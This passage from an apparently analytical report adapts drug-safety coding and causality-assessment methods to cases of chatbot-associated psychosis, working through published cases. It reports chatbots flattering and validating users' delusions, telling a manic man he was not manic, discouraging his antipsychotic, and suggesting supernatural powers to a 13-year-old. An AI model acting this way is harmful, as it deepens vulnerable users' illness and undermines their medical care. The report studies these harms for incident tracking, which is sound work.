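A very detailed dictionary spreads similar events over many codes. Schroll and colleagues note that a coder could file insomnia under 11 different preferred terms, and that 315 terms from an older dictionary corresponded to 943 in MedDRA. This can hide a signal. The International Society of Pharmacovigilance (ISoP, 2017) gives the example of DRESS, a dangerous drug reaction that involves a rash, abnormal blood counts and organ damage. The signal is weaker when coders enter each symptom separately instead of entering the syndrome.

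Analysts deal with this by using Standardised MedDRA Queries, ready-made lists of preferred terms related to one condition. CIOMS's *Development and Rational Use of Standardised MedDRA Queries (SMQs)* (2016) counts 98 main topics in version 18.0. Most queries offer a narrow and a broad search. The narrow search uses only terms that very probably indicate the condition. The broad search adds less specific terms, so it misses fewer cases but returns more irrelevant ones. Some queries also count a case if it contains two or more vague terms of different kinds, none of which would be enough alone. CIOMS stresses that every query misses some cases and that someone still has to read the results.

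The sister's message shows how this could work for chatbots. A narrow search for psychosis would miss it. A broad search for reports coded with both "Thinking abnormal" and a sleep term would find it, along with many reports about people who were just tired and muddled, which a reader could then separate out. Coders can stay close to the reporter's words and leave the judgments to analysts, who can make them openly when they choose the query.

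This works only if the original codes are honest and the accounts behind them survive, as regulators discovered when they examined antidepressants for children.

### "Emotional lability"

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, doctors prescribed newer antidepressants, including paroxetine, to a rapidly growing number of children and adolescents. Paroxetine was initially described as "generally well tolerated" in a trial of adolescents, but patients taking it had an unusual number of events coded as "emotional lability", which normally means rapid changes of mood. Schroll and colleagues report that when the FDA and independent experts looked more closely, they found that all the patients given this label had suicidal tendencies. The trial's coders had filed other suicidal patients under aggression or worsening depression. Schroll and colleagues think the miscoding was probably deliberate.

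In May 2003 the British regulator declared paroxetine unsuitable for depressed patients under 18, and the FDA advised against it a few days later while it waited for more data. The FDA then reviewed eight other paediatric antidepressant studies and also found inconsistent labels, some of which exaggerated the danger. One company had recorded a patient slapping herself in the face as a suicide attempt. An analysis based on these labels could have hidden a real risk or suggested one that did not exist.

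So the FDA commissioned researchers at Columbia University and the New York State Psychiatric Institute to reclassify the events. They developed the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA), which has eight categories.

| Category | How the FDA used it |
|---|---|
| Completed suicide | Suicidal (none occurred in these trials) |
| Suicide attempt | Suicidal |
| Preparatory acts | Suicidal |
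| Suicidal ideation (thoughts) | Suicidal |
| Self-injury, intent unknown | Possibly suicidal, so included only in a worst-case analysis |
| Not enough information | Possibly suicidal, so included only in a worst-case analysis |
| Self-injury without suicidal intent | Not suicidal |
| Other events, such as accidents | Not suicidal |

A suicide attempt requires self-injury and at least some intention to die. When a patient's intention was unreported, unclear or denied, raters could infer it from the circumstances, following written rules. Two of the categories are only for incomplete accounts, so raters never had to assume something was absent because the account didn't mention it.

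### How the Columbia team recoded the events

The data came from 25 trials of nine antidepressants, with 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17. Manufacturers first searched their records for words that suggested self-harm and found 114 possibly suicidal events. The Columbia team thought this search would miss events with misleading labels, so it added every accidental injury, overdose and serious adverse event, which brought the total to 427.

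The companies wrote a short narrative of each event. The FDA removed anything that could identify the drug or show whether the patient had received a placebo, and the Columbia team deleted the original labels. Nine suicide experts then classified the narratives, with three reading each one separately. When the three disagreed, they reread the narrative and, if necessary, discussed it with another expert chairing the discussion. If they still could not agree, the event would count as indeterminate, but they settled every case.

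All three experts initially gave the same answer for 366 of the 427 events, or 86%. The median intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between events, was 0.89 out of 1. The FDA then asked four of its staff, none of them a suicide specialist, to classify 15% of the narratives, including a deliberately large share of difficult ones. The staff agreed with the experts on 89% of these, with a kappa of 0.84. That is much higher than the kappas for most diagnoses in the DSM-5 field trials, even though the clinicians in those trials met their patients. Judging whether a person meant to die is a narrower task than deciding which disorder they have, but the result is encouraging for anyone who has to classify events from documents. However, these narratives were better than most news stories, because the companies had written them from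 trial forms and hospital records specifically for classification.

The recoding changed whether 38 events were classed as possibly suicidal. Raters added 26 events to that category, half of which involved suicidal thoughts. In one of the added events, an 11-year-old boy had threatened to harm himself and gone into hospital, but the original label was only a worsening of major depression. Raters reclassified the other 12 events as not suicidal, mostly because they were self-injury without any wish to die.

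Companies had labelled 78 events as suicide attempts. The experts rejected 45 of those and added one, leaving 34. Agreement between companies and experts was lowest on whether an event was a suicide attempt (kappa 0.53) and highest on whether it was possibly suicidal at all (kappa 0.77).

### What the FDA concluded, and the dispute that followed

Under the new codes, patients on antidepressants still had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than patients on placebo. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) gives the odds ratio as 1.71 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77), meaning the odds of such an event were about 70% higher on the drugs. This estimate was lower and more precise than the one based on the companies' own labels. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents, and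 it later extended the warning to young adults. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but most of the trials had excluded actively suicidal patients.

Critics later argued that the increase was not real. Gibbons and colleagues re-analysed trials of one antidepressant, fluoxetine, using clinicians' answers to a question about suicide on a depression rating scale completed during the trials, and found no extra risk. A rating scale has the advantage of putting the same question to every patient, whereas C-CASA can classify only the events that someone recorded. Spielmans and colleagues reply that the question is too insensitive. They cite an analysis by paroxetine's manufacturer, in which reviewers who did not know which treatment patients had received found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo, while the rating-scale questions showed no difference between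 the groups. This is a strong argument against using the scale, and the re-analysis by Gibbons and colleagues is also limited to fluoxetine.

Better coding cannot correct for any bias in which events were recorded. The Columbia team acknowledged that patients on an active drug may see their doctors more often because of other side effects, and so have more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. Some may also begin to talk about earlier thoughts as they recover. Partly for that reason, trials have moved towards asking every participant about suicidal thoughts. *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments in children* describes the FDA's 2010 recommendation that all trials in psychiatric populations routinely use a questionnaire whose answers fit the C-CASA categories.

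Correctly coded events can also produce misleading totals if analysts assign them to the wrong exposure. A large American trial of treatments for adolescent depression used C-CASA, and its first safety paper reported suicidal events in 10 patients on fluoxetine and 3 on placebo, a statistically significant difference. A later paper, covering a longer period, reported 16 and 12. Spielmans and colleagues explain that 9 of those 12 "placebo" patients were taking an antidepressant when the event occurred, because they had dropped out or switched treatment. Chatbot reports could be miscounted in the same way if a coder files an event under the first product a person used instead of the one they were using at the time.

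C-CASA would have been impossible with only the codes, because the term "emotional lability" does not show that a patient had suicidal thoughts. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* summarises a later example, in which Maund and colleagues examined nine trials of another antidepressant, duloxetine. They found that the coded tables and the written narratives suggested different numbers of suicide-related events, and that the narratives were more informative. An incident database should therefore keep as much of the original account as privacy allows beside every code.

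Incident coders may also need to adapt C-CASA, which in its standard form puts an event that fits several categories into the most severe one. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* applied C-CASA to children's emergency records and changed it to capture children who had both suicidal thoughts and self-injury without suicidal intent. This change avoids the loss of information that occurred in DSM-III when severe diagnoses overrode milder ones.

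### Serious is not the same as severe

Drug regulators use "serious" to describe what an event led to and "severe" to describe how intense it was, although the words mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. An event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect, and regulators can add other medically important events. A rash on the face, ISoP's example, can be severe without being serious. Mild confusion is serious if a hospital admits the patient overnight to investigate it.

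Most MedDRA terms do not specify severity, and safety reports record seriousness in a separate field. For example, *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation*, a study of European reports on a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, selected reports by five preferred terms, including "Suicidal ideation" and "Suicide attempt". It then tabulated the seriousness criteria and the outcome, such as recovered or fatal, separately.

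Separating hospital admission from severity is especially useful for mental health harms, because admission depends on much more than how ill someone is. A man with an intense delusion may stay at home because he lives alone and nobody notices, while another with a milder one goes to hospital because his family is frightened. If a database gave each man a single severity score, the second might well appear sicker. The database can avoid this by recording the admission as a fact, and the intensity only where the account describes it.

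### Grading how certain a case is

Neither measure reflects how good the evidence is. The Brighton Collaboration, an international network founded in 2000, addresses this problem in its case definitions for adverse events after vaccination. Its members knew that one investigator might have full hospital records of an event, while another might have only a few lines from a rural clinic about the same kind of event. If the definition required a scan, poorer countries would appear to have no cases, but if it accepted any description, the count would include many other illnesses.

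Many of the definitions therefore have several levels of certainty. Intussusception, in which one section of a baby's bowel slides inside the next, is Level 1 if a surgeon sees it or suitable imaging shows it. If a baby has the typical signs but there is no such proof, the report can reach only Level 2 or 3, depending on which signs were recorded. All three levels count as cases. Level 4 is for reports with too little information to meet the definition, and Level 5 is for events that turn out not to be cases.

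For chatbot harms, documents would have to replace scans. A general version of the pattern might look like this, with a separate list of required facts for each category.

| Level | Evidence for the required facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical records, dated chat logs or similar direct records document all of them |
| 2 | Direct records document some, and a detailed first-hand account supplies the rest |
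| 3 | A detailed account describes them, but no direct record is available |
| 4 | The account names the harm, or hints at it, without enough facts to check |
| 5 | The evidence shows that the event does not meet the definition |

The sister's message would reach Level 3 at most. A discharge letter describing her brother's beliefs could raise it to Level 2 or 1, while a chat log showing that he and the chatbot had been writing a fantasy story together might move it to Level 5. Editors could upgrade or downgrade the case without changing its event code.

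Publishing the count at each level also helps readers interpret a sudden rise. If reports of "AI psychosis" double in the month after a famous lawsuit, but nearly all of the increase is at Level 4, publicity is a more likely explanation than a rise in illness. An increase at Level 1 would be harder to dismiss, although it could just mean that lawyers had started to obtain more chat logs.

A high level of certainty does not mean that a case is severe, nor does it establish the cause. Hospital records may show beyond reasonable doubt that a man was psychotic but contain nothing about whether the chatbot contributed.

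## Causality assessment: did the chatbot contribute to this person's harm?

A causality assessment is a structured judgement of how likely a product is to have contributed to one person's adverse event. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, so drug safety staff rely on indirect evidence. They check whether the event followed the drug, whether something else could explain it, whether it fades when exposure stops (dechallenge) and whether it returns when exposure resumes (rechallenge). Few doctors will doubt that an antibiotic caused a rash if the rash appears two days after a patient starts the drug, clears when she stops and returns with the next course, but most real cases are much less clear.

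### The WHO-UMC categories

One of the two standard tools comes from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, which collects reports of side effects from around the world. The assessor reads the whole case and picks one of six grades. Two reviews set out the criteria: *Normative Application of Xiyanping Injection*, on reactions to a Chinese medicine, and *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*.

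| Grade | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping and resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible response to stopping, and a satisfactory rechallenge if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Reasonable response to stopping, no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear |
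| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | Not required |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data before choosing a grade | | |
| Unassessable | The report has too little information, or contradicts itself | | |

"Certain" also requires a distinctive event, such as a specific disorder or a recognised effect of the drug. Psychosis has many causes and often looks much the same whichever is responsible.

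The grades can work for more than medicines. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* applied them to a treatment that leaves threads under the skin, and considered withdrawal only where it applied. Unlike an acupuncture session, which has a definite date, chatbot use can build up over months.

### A real case on the Naranjo scale

The other tool uses a points score instead of an overall judgement. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) sets out ten questions that an assessor answers with "yes", "no" or "do not know". Each answer scores between −1 and +2 points. A total of 9 or more means the reaction is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". LiverTox, an American government reference work on drugs and liver injury, gives detailed rules for each answer.

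*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient on whom the scale can be tried. Ms A was 26 and worked in medicine. She took venlafaxine for depression and anxiety and methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and she had never been psychotic. After 36 hours on call with little sleep, she began using ChatGPT for the first time. Among other things, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had made an AI copy of himself for her to discover.

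She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him, and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it reassured her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and delusional. Doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions resolved, and she went home after seven days.

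Pierre and colleagues did not use the Naranjo scale, so the scores below are only an illustration. "Do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No | Ms A | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have earlier reports established this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Pierre and colleagues knew of only one published case, which involved a poison |
| 2. Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 | Her conviction grew during the conversations |
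| 3. Did it improve when exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Doctors changed her medication at the same time |
| 4. Did it return when exposure resumed? | +2 | −1 | 0 | She relapsed, but other things had changed too |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | −1 | Sleep loss, the stimulant or a manic illness could have |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | Nobody tried one |
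| 7. Did blood tests show a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | 0 | A chatbot leaves nothing in the blood |
| 8. Did it get worse or better with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Nobody measured this |
| 9. Had she reacted similarly to an earlier exposure? | +1 | 0 | 0 | She had never used a chatbot before |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | Hospital psychiatrists observed it |

Her case scores 2 in total, which is graded "possible". It would probably get the same grade under the WHO-UMC system, because the timing is reasonable but other causes could also explain the harm.

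Other careful assessors could reach very different totals. A stricter one might suspect that the delusion was already forming when she first asked about her brother, and change the answer to question 2 to "do not know". The total would then be 0, which is "doubtful". A more generous one might give points for the case reports other clinicians have since published, for her recovery, for her relapse and for her growing conviction as the night went on, and treat the other causes as unresolved. The total would then be 8, at the top of "probable".

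Drug cases can be almost as sensitive to a single answer. In *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, Hariri (2026) scored a soldier's psychosis at 4 and noted that a different answer to question 5 would have made the score 7. (The abstract gives the score as 5, which should be "probable", but still calls it "possible".) Hariri also gave the point for improvement after the drug was stopped, even though the soldier was taking an antipsychotic.

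LiverTox tells assessors to score each suspected product separately and treat the one with the highest score as the cause. For Ms A, methylphenidate would score 3, one more than the chatbot, because its official product information already warns of psychotic symptoms. This method puts new products at a disadvantage simply because fewer people have studied them. Question 2 doesn't help separate the suspects either, since it gives two points whether exposure began the night before or years earlier.

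### How often assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to assess 63 published cases. When the assessors had only written definitions of the grades, kappa between pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Six weeks later they assessed the same cases with the scale, and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. They disagreed most on question 5, which covers other causes, and most chatbot cases will depend on that question.

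Later results are less encouraging. LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers agreed on 45% of cases using the Naranjo scale (kappa 0.17) and 72% using RUCAM, a scale designed for liver injury (kappa 0.71). The Naranjo scale has no criteria for how soon liver injury usually starts, how fast it fades or which diagnoses to exclude. A specialised scale might also improve agreement on chatbot cases, but nobody yet knows how soon after heavy use a chatbot-related psychosis would typically begin.

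The Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on the Naranjo questions, has also had mixed results. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors reached a kappa of 0.43 on 37 published cases. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compared the tool with the WHO-UMC system on 48 cases from South African hospitals. Kappa was 0.27 for the Liverpool tool and 0.61 for WHO-UMC, although the four assessors all came from one department and may have shared habits of judgement.

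Assessors using WHO-UMC agreed completely on which cases were "certain", but agreement was only 0.55 out of 1 for "probable" and 0.60 for "possible", where many chatbot cases would fall. Whichever tool they used, one assessor favoured "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely". With the flowchart, they were unsure what to do when the patient had died, when nobody had stopped the drug, or when there was a second suspected cause. An incident database would therefore need at least two assessors per case and written rules for these three situations, which are all common in chatbot reports.

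Some drug safety centres have moved on to statistical methods. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre that uses a Bayesian network to combine probabilities supplied by experts. The paper reports that this cut assessment times from days to hours. For chatbots, the experts would have to guess most of those probabilities.

### What chat logs can replace

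Three of the Naranjo questions make little sense for a chatbot as written. Chatbots have no equivalent of blood levels, no placebo chatbot exists, and "dose" could mean hours of use, number of messages or the kind of reply.

A chat log could be used like a blood test for a drug, to check whether the person received the type of reply suspected of doing harm. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that may put users at risk. They note that the detectors identify behaviour and do not show whether anyone was hurt. There is also no known level of exposure at which such replies become harmful. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 users who reported psychological harm and found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Without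 similar logs from people who stayed well, no one can tell whether that is unusual.

The nearest thing to a placebo is a period when someone uses a chatbot in the same way but it agrees with them much less. Ms A had something like this by accident when her account moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before her relapse. She found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement. An assessor who treated this as a rough placebo would take a point off her score, leaving 1.

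Logs can supply dates, hours and message counts, which case reports often lack. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a collection of published cases and commentary, describes repeated and prolonged use in one entry but notes that nobody had systematically quantified it. Even with exact hours, the effect of chatbot use is hard to separate from that of sleep loss, because someone who types until five in the morning also loses sleep. Sleep loss may be a rival explanation for the harm or one of the ways the chatbot causes it. For Ms A it was probably both. Her work kept her awake before she opened ChatGPT, but she spent the next sleepless night talking to it. A report form should therefore record what kept the person awake as well as how long they slept.

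### Two cases with strong rival explanations

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event, he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and a liquid preparation, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. His ChatGPT transcript starts after he took the drugs. The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but also told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness" and that he was not manic.

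Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. They also describe it as one of several interacting factors in how his condition developed. These statements are compatible if we separate the onset of the mania from what followed. The chatbot discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and when he refused it in the emergency department he cited advice from a chatbot. The evidence that the chatbot contributed is therefore much stronger for the refusal than for the mania. It is still not conclusive, because mania itself makes people refuse treatment, and he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his chatbot use. An assessor should grade each event in a case separately, since one overall grade would hide this difference.

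*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the second case, a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and confusion that came and went. She had a mild fever, heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, and had delusions of grandeur. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot from the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

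She also had a family history of mood disorder, had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a viral infection. Tests found no underlying physical disease. Her symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment with olanzapine and a short course of sedatives, but about two months after she first came to hospital she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. An assessor who finished the assessment when her symptoms cleared would have missed bipolar disorder as an important alternative explanation.

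On the Naranjo scale, the girl scores 2, the same as Ms A: two points for timing and one for clinical observation, minus one for other causes. The man also scores 2 if his exposure began when he first used a chatbot, years earlier. If it began with the intense conversations after the drugs, the order of events is unclear and his score falls to 0. The scale barely distinguishes the three cases, although they differ greatly in their alternative explanations and in what the chatbot did. A database that used the scale would have to define when exposure starts and publish the individual answers along with the total.

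### Does early psychosis explain the heavy use?

All three people used a chatbot heavily before anyone diagnosed them, and many news reports offer little more than this as evidence of cause. The main objection is reverse causation, meaning that the illness may have led to the chatbot use. It runs as follows:

1. Psychosis often develops for weeks or months before diagnosis. During that time a person may sleep badly, avoid friends and become absorbed in an unusual idea.
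2. Someone in this state has more reason to use a chatbot heavily, because it is available at four in the morning and will keep discussing an idea that friends are tired of.
3. Heavy use would therefore often come before a diagnosis even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis.
4. Most reports establish only that heavy use came before the diagnosis.
5. Most reports therefore cannot show that the chatbot contributed.

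The first premise is standard psychiatry, and the second is plausible but less tested. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) allows that people with emerging psychosis may seek out AI companionship. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse.

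Hospital records are consistent both with chatbot use worsening psychosis and with psychosis increasing chatbot use. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found 28 patients at an American medical centre whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, as reported in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Seventeen of them (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only neutral use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But people in early psychosis may also talk to chatbots more, or doctors may ask new patients more questions. The raters mostly judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and seldom that it had triggered new ones.

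The objection holds against reports whose only evidence is timing. The chatbot may still have had an effect, because someone who is already becoming ill can turn to a chatbot and then get worse because of its replies. Four other kinds of evidence could show that this happened in a particular case.

Dated logs can show whether someone wrote about a belief before heavy use began. Treuer and Incze describe a software developer who used a chatbot for emotional support for about a year, at first occasionally and eventually for hours a day, before she became convinced that her husband was secretly writing its replies. Early psychosis explains that order of events less easily than it would explain a single bad week, although loneliness and stress could have driven both the use and the illness. This history also seems to rest on what she and others remembered, not on a log. Even a log records only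 what a person chose to type, so a belief may be much older than its first mention. Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages in order and found that conversations tended to continue much longer after romantic messages, but they still concluded that such topics could "promote or result from" excessive use.

**Change after stopping** chatbot use is weak evidence when treatment starts at the same time, as it did for Ms A and the 13-year-old. The software developer also received an antipsychotic and psychotherapy, and slept more, while she cut down. Reverse causation is possible here too, since someone who is recovering may lose interest in the chatbot. Improvement would be much stronger evidence if it came before any treatment and followed an interruption unrelated to the illness, such as a broken phone or a lapsed subscription.

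**Relapse on resuming** chatbot use is weaker evidence in Ms A's case than it first appears, because other things had also changed. After her discharge, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both of her earlier medicines. She went back to ChatGPT and had long conversations with it, but the delusions returned only three months later, after she lost sleep because of air travel. Sleep loss came shortly before both episodes, so it is at least as plausible a cause as the chatbot. Clinicians cannot ethically ask someone to resume chatbot use as a test, so this evidence will nearly always come from uncontrolled relapses like hers.

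**Content that the chatbot introduced first** is the hardest to reconcile with the objection. Early psychosis may lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night, but it does not determine the chatbot's replies. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark included in the AI Incident Database, that the technology "might not introduce the delusion" but accepts it and reflects it back. Ms A's case largely fits that description. She brought up her brother, and the chatbot introduced the idea of resurrection tools. In the 13-year-old's case, the chatbot appears to have gone further by suggesting powers when she had asked about past lives.

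Content evidence is better at showing that a chatbot shaped a belief, or prompted a particular act, than that it started a psychosis. A person who is becoming psychotic might have found a similar idea on television, so whatever supplied a delusion's content did not necessarily cause the illness. Users can also ask for the content they get, as Ms A did with her "magical realism energy", and the request may be in another conversation. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that they saw only one of the man's chats.

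### Cause, contribution and failure to prevent

People who disagree about a case are sometimes answering different questions. One question is whether the chatbot was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. AIID uses a version of this test to decide whether a system is implicated. The chatbot meets the test in Ms A's case only if she would have stayed well without it, given the same sleepless nights and the same medicines, and nobody knows whether she would have.

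A psychiatrist who was not involved in her care told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. That view is reasonable, but it leaves open the but-for question of whether she would have been harmed without the chatbot. A forest fire needs dry wood as well as a dropped match, but it might not have started without the match.

A chatbot contributes to harm if it makes the harm more likely, earlier, worse or longer, even if some harm would have occurred anyway. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot played "a facilitating or mediating role" in Ms A's first delusions. Because of her second admission, they allow that its role might be more coincidental than causal. UCSF (2026), the university where Ms A was treated, reports that Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis". The preferred term fits whether the chatbot contributed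 or its role was coincidental.

Claiming that a chatbot failed to prevent harm is different from claiming that it caused harm, because the first claim depends on what the chatbot should have done. After his recovery, Shah and Morrin's patient gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. If ChatGPT had suggested this during his illness, he might have accepted treatment sooner, or he might have ignored the suggestion as he ignored his family. Naranjo and colleagues excluded a drug's failure to work from their definition of an adverse reaction, so their scale does not cover such failures. A chatbot database should record failures to prevent harm separately, so that a system that only missed a warning sign is not grouped with one that told a patient to refuse medication.

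### The grades a chatbot report can reach

The WHO-UMC system suits incident reports better than the Naranjo scale. It has explicit grades for missing information, and it does not ask for blood levels or placebos. For a claim that a chatbot contributed to psychosis, the evidence would usually support these grades:

| What the report contains | Highest grade |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis and some chatbot use, with no usable dates and no prospect of more information | Unassessable |
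| A promising account, with logs or medical records that editors may still obtain | Conditional |
| Dated use before a clear worsening, but also sleep loss, drugs or another illness that could explain it | Possible |
| Dated evidence that the person was well before the heavy use, replies that fed the belief, no likely rival, and improvement after stopping that other treatment does not explain | Probable |

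Most well-documented cases will rate no higher than "possible", as Ms A's and the 13-year-old's do. No case of chatbot-associated psychosis can yet be rated "certain", because the condition has no distinctive form that separates it from other psychoses. The Naranjo scale gives similar results. A chatbot case with clear timing, improvement after stopping, clinical observation and no other plausible cause would score 6, which is "probable". If the assessor could not rule out other causes, it would score 4, which is "possible". Clear evidence about sleep, drugs and earlier illness is therefore more useful to an assessor than more transcripts of sycophantic replies.

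A chatbot's contribution is easier to rate "probable" for a specific act than for an illness. Suppose a log shows that a chatbot proposed a dangerous act the user had never mentioned, and the user did it an hour later. Early psychosis might explain why the user was so easily persuaded, but not where the idea came from. Pierre and colleagues cite an earlier published case like this, in which someone became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors can measure bromide in the blood, so they can assess its link to the psychosis with the ordinary tools. Whether the chatbot led the person to take it needs a separate grade, and the best evidence would be the conversation itself.

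## Chatbot-associated psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of touch with the reality that other people share. Clinicians recognise it mainly by delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) and disorganised speech. Many patients also withdraw from others or stop coping with daily life. Psychosis occurs in several disorders, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression, and after taking some drugs. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, warn against confusing psychotic hallucinations with "AI hallucinations", the technical term for false output from a chatbot.

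DSM-5 defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Nielsen and Osler accept this only as a rough guide. Jaspers listed three outward marks of a delusion: certainty, resistance to argument and impossible content. A real delusion can lack any of them. For example, a man's delusion that his wife is unfaithful may happen to be true. The three marks are also a poor way to distinguish delusions from superstition, conspiracy theories and religious experience.

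Diagnostic manuals mostly list the features of psychosis without defining it. In DSM-III, "psychotic" meant "gross impairment in reality testing". Reality testing is the ability to tell one's own wishes and imaginings from outside events. Nielsen and Osler object that this definition makes psychosis sound either fully present or fully absent. They describe psychosis as an estrangement from the shared world, in which people can no longer see how strange their own view looks to others. They add that this estrangement concerns psychiatry only if it brings distress, suffering or poor functioning.

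An incident coder cannot observe estrangement but may find signs of it in an account. The most useful details are how the person reacted when a relative or doctor disagreed with the belief, whether anyone else in their community shares it, and how it affected their life.

### Conditions that are easy to confuse with it

Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood, with great energy and little need for sleep. Some people with mania have delusions, so mania and psychosis overlap. Bergson and colleagues reported on 28 patients whose chatbot use worsened their psychosis, of whom 7 had bipolar disorder with psychotic features and 7 had schizophrenia. Ms A's illness fitted either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis. A coder should therefore enter both codes when an account describes both mania and psychosis, and only the mania code when the person was sleepless, elated and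 full of plans but not deluded.

An overvalued idea is a belief that dominates someone's life but that they can still doubt, at least a little. Tong and colleagues think that some reported cases of "AI psychosis" are overvalued ideas that an agreeable chatbot has strengthened. The case of a 47-year-old Canadian who came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory shows how hard it can be to distinguish an overvalued idea from a delusion. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, report that he remained convinced despite outside evidence against it, which points towards a delusion. "Overvalued idea" would fit better if he had dropped the theory as soon as a mathematician rejected it.

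Religious and fringe beliefs can sound as strange as delusions in a written report. A woman who says that angels guide her may belong to a church where everyone says this, and a coder unfamiliar with the church could mistake her faith for an illness. But a chatbot's agreement should not count as agreement from a community, because users can lead a chatbot to agree with almost anything. Falling in love with a chatbot is also not psychotic in itself. Nielsen and Osler compare it to grieving for a character in a film, since developers designed these products to produce attachment.

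Delusions about AI can occur in people who have never used a chatbot, and they resemble older delusions about machines, such as James Tilly Matthews's "air loom". *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) distinguishes delusions about a technology from delusions built through long interaction with it. A man who believes that an AI controls the traffic lights has a delusion about technology, but his case counts as chatbot-associated psychosis only if he discussed the belief with a chatbot while it was forming or getting worse.

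### Folie à deux

In folie à deux, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to someone close to them who was not previously psychotic. The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret described it in the nineteenth century. DSM-5 and ICD-11 no longer treat it as a separate diagnosis.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) compare what happens between some users and their chatbots with folie à deux, in which two people share a delusion. They tested part of the idea by having two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other. One played a user with a set level of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from encouraging paranoia to asking neutral questions. In each of 300 simulated conversations, the pair spent ten turns discussing a worrying event at work. Each side's paranoia increased the other's.

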